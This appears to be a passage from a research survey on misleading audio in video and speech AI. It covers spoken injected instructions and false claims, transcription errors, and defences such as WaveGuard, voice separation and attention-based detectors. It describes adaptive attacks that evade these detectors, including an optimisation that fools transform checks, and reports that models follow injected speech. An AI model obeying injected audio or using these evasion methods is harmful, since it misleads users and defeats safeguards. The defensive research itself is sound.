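"The answer is" is an odd phrase to hear in a video, and a model that gives the planted answer may be responding to it as a hint about the test. The planted answer therefore doesn't necessarily show how the model interpreted the events. Similarly, a student who heard the phrase during an exam might pick the announced option without changing their mind about what the video showed.

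For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the hint about which option to choose may account for most of the effect. "The answer is B" contains no information about the video, but it raised the share of planted answers to 33.47%, about 20 points above the rate for unrelated speech. Reading out the whole option added only two more points. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the full text had a much larger effect than the letter. This could mean that the model used the speech as evidence about the video, but it could also have simply matched the speech to the option, because the wording was identical.

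The sentences written by GPT-4o-mini worked best on both models. Each was written to promote a particular option, so they may be weaker evidence that the models believed what they heard than ordinary remarks about the video would be. A written reminder to distrust spoken directions barely helped Qwen2.5-Omni. This is slight evidence against the idea that the model was simply obeying the speech, although it may just have failed to apply the reminder.

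An ordinary false statement paired with an open question would test more directly whether a model accepts a spoken claim as true. Suppose the voice in the press-conference clip says, "Engineers have since declared the bridge safe," and the user asks what is known about the bridge. The model could not match the sentence to an answer option or take it as a hint about which answer to choose. A careful answer would attribute the claim to an unidentified voice rather than present it as fact.

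Chen and Ghadiyaram's robot experiment is a clearer case of a model following an added instruction. Qwen2.5-Omni received two camera images and a spoken instruction, and had to select one of ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. No robot carried out the tasks. With the original instruction alone, the model chose correctly in 180 of 200 trials, and adding the irrelevant remark "The lights are on" did not change this result. When a second voice named a different task, the model chose that task 50 times, rising to 140 when the same words also appeared in the camera image. Neither voice says anything false about the room, so the model only has to choose which instruction to follow, and nothing in the audio clearly identifies one speaker as the user.

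Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested obedience and belief separately on five audio-native models, without video. In the obedience test, a user typed a question about a recording, for example about the limits of web-based visualisation tools, while a voice in the recording asked about their strengths. The measure is the reverse of an attack success rate:

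defence success rate = failed attacks / all attacks

GPT-4o-audio kept to the user's question only 3% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 10%, while Qwen-omni-turbo managed 92% and Phi-4-Multimodal 94%.

In the belief test, the added voice expressed a prejudice. One recording had a woman saying that she was going shopping, followed by a remark that people often assume women lack technical aptitude. The user asked whether the speaker could be trusted as an engineer. Without the remark, the published example answer was that the recording didn't say. With it, the answer was no. Hou and colleagues rated the answers for harm and consistency and calculated:

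context robustness score = 1 / (1 + change in average rating + change in spread of ratings)

A score of 1 means the remark made no difference. GPT-4o-audio scored 0.99, while Qwen-omni-turbo scored 0.43. The models' ranking reversed between the tests, which suggests that following a stranger's instruction and accepting a stranger's claim are separate weaknesses. But GPT-4o-audio's high score might be due to safety training against prejudice, which would not protect it from a harmless-sounding lie about a bridge.

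A third test is less convincing. The researchers added sounds such as a flushing toilet to a conversation and asked the model where the conversation was taking place. They counted "bathroom" as a failure, although it is a sensible inference from the audio.

Hou and colleagues also found that models which follow instructions better tend to resist added speech less. With only five models, that trend could easily be a coincidence. It could also arise because a model that understands less speech, like PandaGPT, has less to obey. If so, improving a model's speech understanding could make it both more useful and easier to mislead, unless it also learned whose words to act on.

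## Experiments on how transcription errors change an LLM's answers

A language model reading a transcript can sometimes work out what a speaker said even where the speech recogniser got it wrong. To find out how often, researchers compare the model's answers from a correct transcript with its answers from the recogniser's transcript. Pulikodan and colleagues used this comparison for their answer error rate. Several newer experiments also add noise to the recordings in steps to show how quickly the answers get worse as transcription errors increase.

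### Korean questions in rising noise

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, used 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, a Korean reading test that pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. They had a synthetic voice read the questions and mixed in noise at seven signal-to-noise ratios, from 20 dB down to −10 dB. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the questions, and four language models answered them using the passages, which were supplied as correct written text.

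Jung and Choi measured transcription errors per character, because Korean word spacing is ambiguous. They scored the answers in two ways. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's answer that also appears in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that appears in the model's answer. The table gives exact match and F1 as percentages.

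| Question | Character error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | SOLAR-10.7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-3.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 72.9 / 81.9 | 56.9 / 66.3 | 75.4 / 84.9 | 78.2 / 87.0 |
| Clean speech | 3.2% | 72.3 / 81.3 | 55.8 / 65.2 | 74.7 / 84.1 | 77.5 / 86.3 |
| 20 dB | 3.5% | 72.3 / 81.1 | 55.9 / 65.4 | 74.3 / 83.9 | 77.8 / 86.5 |
| 15 dB | 3.9% | 72.1 / 81.1 | 55.5 / 65.1 | 74.1 / 83.7 | 77.5 / 86.3 |
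| 10 dB | 4.7% | 71.5 / 80.6 | 55.9 / 65.2 | 74.0 / 83.5 | 77.3 / 86.0 |
| 5 dB | 6.9% | 70.5 / 79.5 | 54.5 / 63.6 | 73.0 / 82.4 | 75.3 / 83.9 |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 67.8 / 76.1 | 53.3 / 62.3 | 70.5 / 79.9 | 72.3 / 80.8 |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 59.0 / 66.6 | 47.1 / 55.6 | 62.3 / 71.0 | 63.8 / 71.8 |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 45.6 / 51.8 | 39.3 / 46.9 | 50.5 / 58.0 | 51.5 / 58.6 |

Moderate noise (5 dB) lowered every model's F1 by only two to three points from its score with the correct text. At −10 dB, the models kept between 63% and 71% of that score, and SOLAR, the weakest of the four, kept the largest share. Stronger models gave better answers at every noise level but were no better at compensating for the recogniser's errors. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so today's largest models might infer more from a garbled question.

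With half the characters in the questions wrong, the models still gave exactly the right answer to roughly 40% to 50% of them. The correct passage probably explains much of this, since it limits what the question could be about and contains the answer without errors. When a cascade answers questions about a video, the transcript replaces the passage, so a transcription error can corrupt the text that contains the answer.

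A one-character transcription error can also lead an LLM to a wrong answer. Many Korean words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable units, each written as a single character, so one wrong character can produce a different word. Jung and Choi found 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B's answer exactly matched the reference answer in 53.4% of these cases, compared with 72.3% for all the questions in clean speech. This gap may overstate the effect of the error, because questions that Whisper gets wrong may be harder anyway, and the paper gives no score for the same questions without the error. Exact match was slightly lower for errors in content words (53.2%) than for errors in grammatical particles (55.3%), but with only 150 particle errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

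Warning the models about transcription errors barely helped. Jung and Choi added a note to the prompt saying that the question came from a speech recogniser and might contain errors, and asked the model to infer the original meaning. The note didn't identify the wrong word or restore any of the lost sound. Averaged over the seven noise levels, exact match fell from 65.52% to 64.84% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.62% to 48.15% for SOLAR. It changed by less than one point for the two larger models, and only Qwen2.5-32B improved.

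Jung and Choi also gave the spoken questions directly to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio-native model whose language component is based on Qwen2.5-7B. It beat the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B at every noise level, by an average of 5.5 points of exact match. They call this result preliminary because they tested only one audio-native model, and only on synthetic Korean speech.

On clean speech, the audio-native model scored 76.1%, which is more than Qwen2.5-7B scored with the correct text (72.9%). Avoiding transcription errors can't explain that part of its lead, though its additional training might. The better evidence for direct audio is that the model's exact match fell by 20.6 points between clean speech and noisy speech at −10 dB, while the cascade's fell by 26.7.

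### Which errors context can repair

A language model that has only the transcript must infer the spoken words from the written ones and their context. In terms of probability:

P(spoken | written, context) ∝ P(written | spoken) × P(spoken | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the chance that the recogniser would write these words if the speaker had said the candidate words. The second is how well the candidate fits the rest of the text. A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but the formula shows what information it can use.

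If a transcript reads "the minister said the bridge was sage", the model can repair the error because the context strongly favours "safe", which sounds almost the same. If the recogniser drops "not" from "the minister did not say the bridge was safe", the remaining sentence is just as plausible as the original. The model then has more reason to trust the transcript than to assume an error, because recognisers are usually right. Names and numbers cause the same difficulty. "Fifteen" and "fifty" fit most sentences about money equally well, so a model can choose correctly only if the right figure, or something that implies it, appears elsewhere.

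Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested which kinds of words matter most. They converted transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into synthetic speech, added echo and office noise, and transcribed the result with a small version of Whisper. They then restored one kind of word at a time from the correct text and measured how much the answers improved for the amount of repair:

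effectiveness = relative improvement in the answers / √(reduction in word error rate)

When GPT-4o-mini answered questions, effectiveness was 0.31 for names, 0.21 for nouns in general, 0.09 for verbs and 0.07 for adverbs. Names scored highest for all four language models on this task, and for three of the four on summaries. One likely reason is that a model can often guess a missing verb from the words around it but can't guess a surname. Another is that the questions ask for short extracts from the conversation, many of which are probably names, which would make names look more important than they are for other tasks.

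Errors in names also cause problems when a system searches for information. Many systems split a large collection of text into passages, retrieve those that seem relevant to a question, and give only these to the language model. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, tested four such systems on 3,000 questions that require facts from several documents. Synthetic voices read each question in four English accents, and Whisper large-v3 transcribed the recordings.

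Whisper made the most errors with the Nigerian-accented voice. On HotpotQA, one of the three question collections, these errors reduced the simplest system's F1 from 61.7% to 51.3% and the most elaborate system's from 73.0% to 58.8%. Bao concludes that elaborate retrieval amplifies transcription errors, because the most elaborate system lost more points. As a share of the original score, though, the losses were similar, at 17% for the simplest system and 19% for the most elaborate. On the other two collections, the simplest system lost 29% and 15%, and the most elaborate lost 30% and 19%. Elaborate retrieval didn't reduce the effect of transcription errors, but it didn't increase it much either, and the most elaborate system still gave better answers than the simplest one.

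On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset full of names, a name was mistranscribed in 87% to 96% of the cases where a system lost a correct answer. For example, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", and the simplest system then picked the wrong film. Transcribing each question five times with different amounts of randomness recovered at most 2.5% of the lost F1. Replacing names with similar-sounding ones from the documents recovered 4% to 11%.

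In Bao's experiment, the documents were correct and the questions contained the errors. Someone searching a video archive is more likely to type a name correctly when the transcript has it wrong. The mismatch is similar, so the search could fail in the same way, but the experiment didn't test this. Errors in short grammatical words accounted for no more than 1% of the simplest system's lost answers, but this doesn't show that a missing "not" is harmless, because few of the questions are likely to depend on a negation. Neither Bao nor Shapira and colleagues tested negation separately.

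### Summaries of meetings and consultations

Summaries seem less sensitive to transcription errors than answers to precise questions, because a summary leaves out most of what people said. Shapira and colleagues had four language models summarise 35 meetings, either as a whole or in response to a request about a particular topic. Quality generally didn't fall by a statistically significant amount until the word error rate reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across models. Even when the drop in quality across 281 summaries is too small to detect, some of them can be seriously wrong.

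The kind of error mattered as well as the number. The researchers took transcripts with a word error rate of about 90% and repaired only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which lowered the rate to about 40%. GPT-4o-mini summarized these much better than unrepaired transcripts with the same error rate. The errors left in the repaired transcripts were mostly in words such as "the" and "of". *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations, notes that word error rate can count hesitations, false starts and repetitions as errors although they hardly affect the meaning.

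For *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues recorded simulated conversations between speakers with African accents, including 20 medical consultations. Nine language models each summarised the consultations twice, once from human transcripts and once from transcripts by Whisper large-v3. Whisper's word error rate on the medical recordings was 23.8%. OpenAI's o1 then rated the summaries on six criteria, including whether they gave the right diagnosis and treatment and whether they contained invented information.

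The researchers report that ratings were on average 2 to 5 points lower, out of 100, when the summaries came from Whisper's transcripts. Results for individual models varied more widely. Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.1 points and GPT-4o lost 2.0, while Gemma-2-9B gained 0.2 and Phi-3-mini gained 2.9. The average over all nine models is a loss of 2.1 points. The gains are probably chance, because a worse transcript is unlikely to have helped and the test used only 20 consultations and one run per model. Clinicians rated the summaries made from human transcripts, but not those made from Whisper's, and their scores broadly agreed with o1's.

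A second measure, BERTScore, did not fall significantly, and it rose slightly for six of the nine models. BERTScore represents each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, then measures how closely the lists for a summary match those for a reference summary. Two drug names used in the same kind of sentence can have similar lists, so replacing one with the other may hardly change the score. A developer who tested a summariser only with BERTScore could conclude that transcription errors do no harm.

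### Corrections that add errors

Some systems use a language model to correct the transcript. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. GPT-5.1 received the recogniser's top five transcriptions of each sentence and produced a corrected version. The word error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9% on a public collection of recordings. It fell from 21.1% to 13.8% on new recordings of texts that were not available online, so memorised training text can't be the only reason for the improvement.

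In one sentence, the speaker said that only about twenty people were at an information evening. None of the five guesses contained the Frisian word for "only", *mar*, but GPT-5.1 restored it using the rest of the sentence and similar-sounding words such as *mat*. On the public recordings, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 errors, left 2,115 and introduced 422 new ones, about one for every four it fixed.

Correction is riskier when the model gets only one version of the transcript. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate the good and bad effects that a single error rate combines:

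improvement in word error rate = (words repaired − words damaged + extra words removed) / words spoken

In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its own transcripts and those of a separate speech recogniser, with and without the audio. The table shows its break rate, the share of error-free transcripts to which it added at least one error.

| Recordings | Own transcript, without → with audio | Separate recogniser's transcript, without → with audio |
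|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% → 2.6% | 18.1% → 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% → 1.0% | 4.0% → 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% → 2.3% | 13.8% → 6.9% |

Without the audio, Gemini changed a correct "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing", which is at least as plausible in a medical note. It also replaced "oxyconosol", a misspelling of the antifungal oxiconazole, with OxyContin, an opioid, turning an obvious error into a convincing one. With the audio, Gemini kept "loss of hair" and wrote "oxiconazole" correctly. It could also recover "seizure" where Whisper had written "see you soon", an error that is hard to correct from the text alone.

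When Gemini corrected Whisper's medical transcripts without audio, its repairs and new errors nearly cancelled out. The overall word error rate changed by only 0.05 percentage points, so it did not reflect the damage from the new errors. When Gemini also had the audio, the rate improved by 1.5 points.

Some of the "broken" transcripts contain only harmless changes, such as different spacing in a compound word. The instructions also differed between the tests with and without audio, so the audio may not explain the whole improvement. Voxtral-Small, an open model that rarely changed anything without audio, didn't show the same pattern. The break rates therefore describe a model that edits freely, not every corrector.

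The five guesses in the Frisian study gave GPT-5.1 some indirect evidence about the sound, which may be why correction worked better there. But several guesses don't help if they all contain the same mistake. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) examines failed corrections of search requests to a voice assistant. In 41% of them, every guess had the key phrase wrong.

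### Videos with subtitles

None of the studies here includes the obvious experiment of asking a model the same questions about the same videos, once with human subtitles and once with automatic ones, but several come close.

Some experiments compare a model's answers with and without subtitles. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data, subtitles raised the accuracy of 19 models by a median of 3.1 percentage points. The benefit was larger for long videos in *Video-MME* (2024), where subtitles improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 2.8 points on short videos and 10.1 points on long ones. *MMBench-Video* (2024) used subtitles generated by YouTube, which improved GPT-4o's answers even though about half the videos had none. Automatic subtitles can therefore be useful despite their errors. The size of the benefit also roughly indicates how much a model loses when subtitles are unreadable,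 but a fluent false subtitle can do more harm than a missing one.

Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, added faulty subtitles to videos. They imitated a recogniser's errors, shifted the subtitles out of step with the picture, and measured how many correct answers survived:

resist rate = questions answered correctly both before and after the change / questions answered correctly before it

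With faulty subtitles, the 14 models kept between 88% and 98% of their correct answers. They kept between 52% and 91% when the researchers added captions written to contradict the right answer, such as "closing the door" over a shot of someone opening it. GPT-5.1 kept about 96% with the faulty subtitles and 82% with the misleading captions.

The high resist rates are weak evidence that transcription errors are harmless in video. Many of the questions are about visible things, such as actions, objects and their order, so a model could ignore the subtitles and still answer correctly. Questions about what someone said would be a harder test. The misleading captions are also more like the false on-screen text in Chen and Ghadiyaram's experiments than like ordinary recognition errors.

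*Lost in Transcription* (2026) compared how human viewers responded to videos with accurate and automatic subtitles. The researchers tested seven transcription services and took the faulty subtitles from the least accurate, Google Meet, which had an average word error rate of 31%. Viewers rated both the speakers and the content lower when the subtitles contained errors. The study measured people's opinions of the videos, so it doesn't show whether a language model would give wrong answers.

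### A misheard price

In a hypothetical video of a council meeting, an engineer says, "The bearings have worn out, and the repair will cost fifteen million dollars." A chair scrapes over the end of "fifteen", leaving the recogniser's decoder with weak evidence for either "fifteen" or "fifty", and both fit the sentence. It outputs, "The bare rings have worn out, and the repair will cost fifty million dollars."

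The transcript has three errors in 13 words, a word error rate of 23%. Two come from "bare rings", which counts as one wrong word and one extra word. The language model can easily correct these, since bridges have bearings and "bare rings" makes no sense. That reduces the error rate to 8%. But nothing indicates that the price is wrong, so the model's summary states that the bearings have worn out and will cost $50 million to repair. Earlier in the meeting, the treasurer said that the city had a reserve of $20 million. A user who asks whether the reserve can cover the repair is wrongly told that it can't.

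The engineer's slide might show "$15 million", but a cascade that passes only the transcript to the language model can't use it. The experiments on questions, summaries and text correction included no pictures, so they can't measure how often a picture would reveal a wrong word. *Speech Recognition on TV Series with Video-guided Post-ASR Correction* (2025) describes a corrector that also receives information from the video's pictures, which could help in such a case. A misleading picture could also make the corrector change a correct word.

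These experiments also don't test errors chosen by an attacker. Background noise damages words regardless of their importance, and many of the resulting errors are easy to repair or don't affect the answer. An attacker would change only an important detail, such as a price, so that the false sentence was as plausible as the original. The finding that summaries tolerate a word error rate of about 20% doesn't show that they would tolerate such an attack, because changing one word barely affects the error rate of a long transcript.

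## Tests of defences against misleading audio

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a defence works and computes a perturbation to get past it. Several defences that looked nearly perfect failed against adaptive attacks, so a test in which the attacker knows nothing of the defence gives only an upper limit on how well it works. Most published tests use computed perturbations or hidden commands rather than ordinary false sentences, which are harder to catch because they sound like any other speech.

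### Changing the sound and comparing transcripts

A perturbation that makes a speech recogniser output a chosen sentence often stops working if the recording changes slightly, while the transcript of ordinary speech stays much the same. A detector can therefore transcribe a recording with and without a change, and flag the recording if the two transcripts differ too much.

*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) describes an early version that only cuts the recording short. It transcribes part of the recording, such as the first half, and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. A perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on half of it, so the two transcripts should differ. The check withstood the adaptive attacks its developers tried. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later tested it with a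 perturbation computed to work for several cuts at once. According to Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues in *WaveGuard* (2021), that attack fooled the detector every time and needed very little extra sound.

WaveGuard changes the whole recording instead of cutting it, and measures the difference between the transcripts in characters:

difference = character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other / length of the longer transcript

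Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues tried five changes on 100 short recordings. Three were simple: lowering the sampling rate and restoring it, rounding the samples to fewer levels, and weakening the lowest and highest frequencies. The fourth reduced the sound to a mel spectrogram and rebuilt a waveform from it. The fifth, linear predictive coding, described the speech with a simple model of the vocal tract and resynthesised it.

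When the attacker was unaware of WaveGuard, the defence distinguished clean recordings from targeted attacks with 95% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 83% to 92% for an untargeted universal perturbation, which only garbles the original words. The two transcripts WaveGuard compares therefore differ less than when an attacker substitutes a new sentence.

An attacker who knows about WaveGuard needs both transcripts to contain the chosen text. If g(x + d) is the changed copy of the altered recording, the problem becomes:

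minimise over d: loss(x + d, t) + loss(g(x + d), t) + λ × size(d)

The researchers tested this on DeepSpeech. In the table, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The right-hand column gives the perturbation's peak as a percentage of the recording's peak. Without any defence, 0.5% was enough for the attack to work.

| Change to the sound | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware, perturbation at most about 3% of peak | Peak at which the check failed |
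|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 100% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 18% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 15% |

Filtering gave almost no protection. The last two changes gave more because they keep little except the features that make speech intelligible, so they remove a perturbation unless it alters those features. An attacker could still defeat them, but only with a sound that most listeners would notice. However, WaveGuard's own developers designed that attack, and the history of the cutting check suggests that somebody else might find a quieter one.

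The defence adds a modest amount of processing time. It transcribes everything twice, and the slowest of the changes to the audio took 0.8 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech to transcribe a clip. When the attacker did not know about the defence, it could catch nearly all targeted attacks without false alarms on clean clips. The test clips were short recordings of one person speaking. A soundtrack with music and several voices may produce two different transcripts even if nobody has tampered with it.

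WaveGuard has done badly on audio-native models. Chen and colleagues tested all its changes except the mel spectrogram against AudioHijack, their attack disguised as reverberation. The models they tested write no transcript, so they compared each model's output probabilities before and after each change. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attacked recording as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and all four changes scored below 0.6. Chen and colleagues think the changes left the reverberation largely intact, but they also consider the probabilities an unstable signal. The test therefore doesn't show that WaveGuard would fail on a speech recogniser attacked in the same way.

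Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85. But at the alarm threshold where the miss rate equalled the false-alarm rate, both were between 21% and 36%.

*ALMGuard* (2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are recordings meant to make a model break its safety rules. The defence adds a protective perturbation to the sound, only in frequency bands that matter for jailbreaks but little for understanding speech. It cut the average success rate of jailbreaks to 4.6% across four models, with comparable performance on harmless tasks. A model can repeat a false claim about a bridge without breaking a safety rule, so this result is weak evidence that the defence works against misleading speech.

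### Comparing several recognisers

Since targeted attacks rarely transfer, a service could run two recognisers of different designs and look for passages where their transcripts differ. If a perturbation makes Whisper write that the minister called the bridge safe, the other recogniser will probably still transcribe what the minister said. Its transcript replaces the transcript of the changed copy that WaveGuard uses for comparison.

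The two models should have little in common. AudioHijack recordings computed on Voxtral-Mini, for example, often worked on Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder. Attacks can also transfer well between unrelated systems. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues describe Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack that used a substitute model to hide commands in music. It succeeded with 98% of its target commands on voice assistants from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

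To defeat a comparison, one recording has to make every recogniser write the same false sentence, which is harder than fooling each one with a separate recording. An attacker who has the parameters of all of them can include them all in the calculation:

minimise over d: loss₁(x + d, t) + loss₂(x + d, t) + … + λ × size(d)

An attacker could adapt the attack on WaveGuard to try to fool several models with the same audio, rather than one model with both the audio and a changed copy. This may need a louder perturbation, and it may not work at all. When Raina and colleagues computed a single audio segment to mute four English versions of Whisper, it muted only two.

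Ordinary errors also make disagreement between recognisers harder to interpret. Two recognisers that each get 5% of words wrong can differ on as many as 10% of them, and losing "not" from the ten-word sentence about the bridge is also a 10% difference. A check that only counts differing words would either miss the lost "not" or raise constant false alarms. Checking which words differ, and flagging negations, names and numbers, would be more useful. Recognisers can also agree on a wrong transcript, because they share some errors. For instance, all the models tested for HALAS transcribed "thank you" when nobody had said it.

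None of this helps against a clearly audible added sentence. Good recognisers will all transcribe it correctly, and their agreement could make it look more trustworthy.

### Separating the voices

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), a defence that looks for a second speaker. It protects AI assistants from an attacker who plays a spoken command while the user is talking. One model splits the sound into a dominant track and a secondary one. If the secondary track is loud enough, another model converts each voice into a list of numbers, and CADV measures the cosine similarity of the two lists. A low similarity suggests two different people. A speech recogniser then transcribes the secondary track, and CADV blocks the input if that track contains meaningful words. The user doesn't have to register a voice in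 advance.

CADV detected up to 96% of attacks, depending on the type. Averaged over ten types, it reduced the share of attacks that the assistants followed from 49% to 14%. It worked less well against the types most like ordinary added speech, which used a foreign language, a dialect or a changed speaking speed, and between 19% and 29% of those still succeeded. Two defences that only added instructions to the prompt did less well than CADV on the one model where Liu and colleagues compared them.

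The false alarms depended heavily on the surroundings. The researchers mixed 200 harmless instructions with background noise from each of six places:

| Background | Harmless instructions blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

The meeting is the closest of these to a video soundtrack. CADV treats one voice as the user's and anyone else who says something meaningful as suspect. In an interview, either the guest or the reporter would be suspect. A documentary's narrator speaks over the people on screen, and an interpreter's voice may cover most of a foreign speech. CADV's rule for blocking input looks unsuitable for films and interviews, though Liu and colleagues didn't test it on either.

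The defence could also mistake the original speaker for the intruder if an attacker adds a false sentence loudly enough to put it in the dominant track. Liu and colleagues expect CADV to be less reliable if an attacker replays or clones the user's voice, and they leave both cases to future work. Cloning is a particular concern for video because the clip itself provides a sample of the speaker's voice.

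The separation step might still be useful if the system labelled the voices instead of blocking them. A transcript that attributed "Engineers have since declared the bridge safe" to an unknown speaker would at least give the language model a reason for caution. The CADV tests don't address whether the model would act on the label.

### Asking for another recording

Zhang and colleagues tested a different defence, Distributional Requery Guard, against their inaudible low-frequency signal. It measures how a recording's energy is spread across frequencies and compares this with typical clean and altered recordings. If the recording looks altered, the system asks the user to repeat what they said. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to rely only on what is intelligible and consistent across them.

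Detection worked well when the guard's training data suited the recordings. On general questions about sounds, the best version caught 99% of altered recordings, and 99% of its alarms were correct. A version trained only on audiobooks caught every altered recording in a set of emotional speech, but only 59% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, it also flagged 69 of every 100 clean ones.

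With a clean second recording, the average accuracy of six models rose from 28.5% to 46.1%. Part of the remaining shortfall is probably unrelated to the attack, because the models were poor at naming emotions even from clean sound. The gain was smaller when the second recording also contained the signal. To measure the guard's effect on clean inputs, the researchers made three models use two recordings for each one. Ten of the 12 scores changed by no more than three points, but Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the general questions fell from 75% to 62%. The researchers didn't test the guard against an attacker who knew about it.

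A second recording also restored more accuracy than suppressing the low frequencies. This is surprising, since speech lies well above 20 Hz and should survive such a filter. Clipping is one possible explanation. If the added signal pushes the sound wave past the largest value the file can hold, clipping flattens the speech too, and filtering can't restore it.

Someone asking about an uploaded video usually can't get a second recording, because the speaker won't repeat the statement and downloading the file again gives the same altered sound. Another bystander's clip could serve as the second recording, and it would expose both an added sentence and a computed signal. This would only work for public events that several people recorded, and the system would have to find the other clip and align it with the first.

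### Training and warnings

Chen and Ghadiyaram tried to teach Qwen2.5-Omni to ignore false speech by fine-tuning it to name the original sound in AudioSet videos with a misleading voice added. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on the same task without the added voice. They also tried a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions embedded in the video. The table gives the results on 1,585 WorldSense questions.

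| Version | Accuracy, original videos | Accuracy, false speech | Planted answers, false speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7% | 24.1% | 60.6% |
| With warning in prompt | 49.3% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned on clean videos | 49.8% | 25.4% | 58.3% |
| Fine-tuned on attacked videos | 48.6% | 28.1% | 52.0% |

Training on attacked videos was the most effective of the defences tested, and it barely reduced performance on the original videos. But training on clean videos produced about a quarter of the same improvement, so that part may come from ordinary practice. Measured from the baseline of about 18% without added speech, training on attacked videos reduced the effect of the added speech by only a fifth.

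The training task was also quite different from the test. Learning to name a sound such as a bark may not teach a model much about a voice that reads out the answer to a complicated question. Training on more varied false statements might work better, but the model would still need to be able to use genuine narration. The fine-tuned model's steady accuracy on the original videos is encouraging in that respect. The researchers didn't adapt the speech to the fine-tuned model, so an attacker who tried different wording might mislead it more often than their test did.

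Warnings also did little to stop AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues gave Voxtral-Mini a prompt with examples of normal and hijacked conversations, and the success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most types of attack. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which compares defences on a range of open models, finds that a defensive prompt usually reduces jailbreaks more than a separate input filter, but often makes models refuse a larger share of harmless requests.

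Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request caught 28% of the AudioHijack attacks, with false alarms on 4% of clean recordings. The check worked best on openly malicious answers. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear, since those answers look like ordinary failures. A false statement about the bridge might also pass, because it would answer the user's question.

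### Watching the model's attention

The most accurate detector that Chen and colleagues tried examines the inside of the model. AudioHijack draws attention away from the user's request and towards the altered sound, so they measured the difference:

attention shift = attention to the recording − attention to the user's request

They calculated this for each attention head in every layer and trained a simple classifier on the results. It caught 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. They then weakened the part of the attack that steers attention. The detector caught only 69% of these recordings, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. An attacker who knows about the detector can therefore avoid it fairly often with only a small drop in the attack's success rate.

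Even the original figures would cause trouble on a large video service, where altered videos are presumably rare. If p is the share of videos that are altered, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of clean videos that it flags:

share of alarms that are correct = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If the test used equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one video in a thousand were altered, only about one in 20 flagged videos would contain an attack. The detector would therefore make more sense as a trigger for a quick second check than as a reason to block a video.

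It also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. It may not detect other attacks, such as the low-frequency signal, which shifts attention the other way.

### Checking speech against the picture and captions

None of these defences compares the words in a soundtrack with the speaker's lips, the scene or a separate set of captions. Chen and Ghadiyaram suggest consistency checks between sound and picture as future work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success at spotting swapped cooking narration suggests that such checks might work, though a single false sentence would be harder to catch.

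Comparing lip movements with the audio could reveal that the minister didn't speak an added sentence, if the camera showed the minister's face at the time. It couldn't distinguish a malicious voice from that of a narrator or a reporter behind the camera. Many claims are even harder to check against the picture, such as a claim that engineers have declared a bridge safe.

Automatic captions are not an independent check on altered audio, because they are generated from it. Captions that a person typed from the original recording would expose the alteration, but the model has to weigh the two sources sensibly. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, which tests models on more than 57,000 conflicts between speech and text, finds that they tend to follow the text even when instructed to rely on the audio. This tendency would protect the user if the captions were accurate, but if an attacker had written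 them and left the audio alone, it would lead the model to reject what the minister really said.
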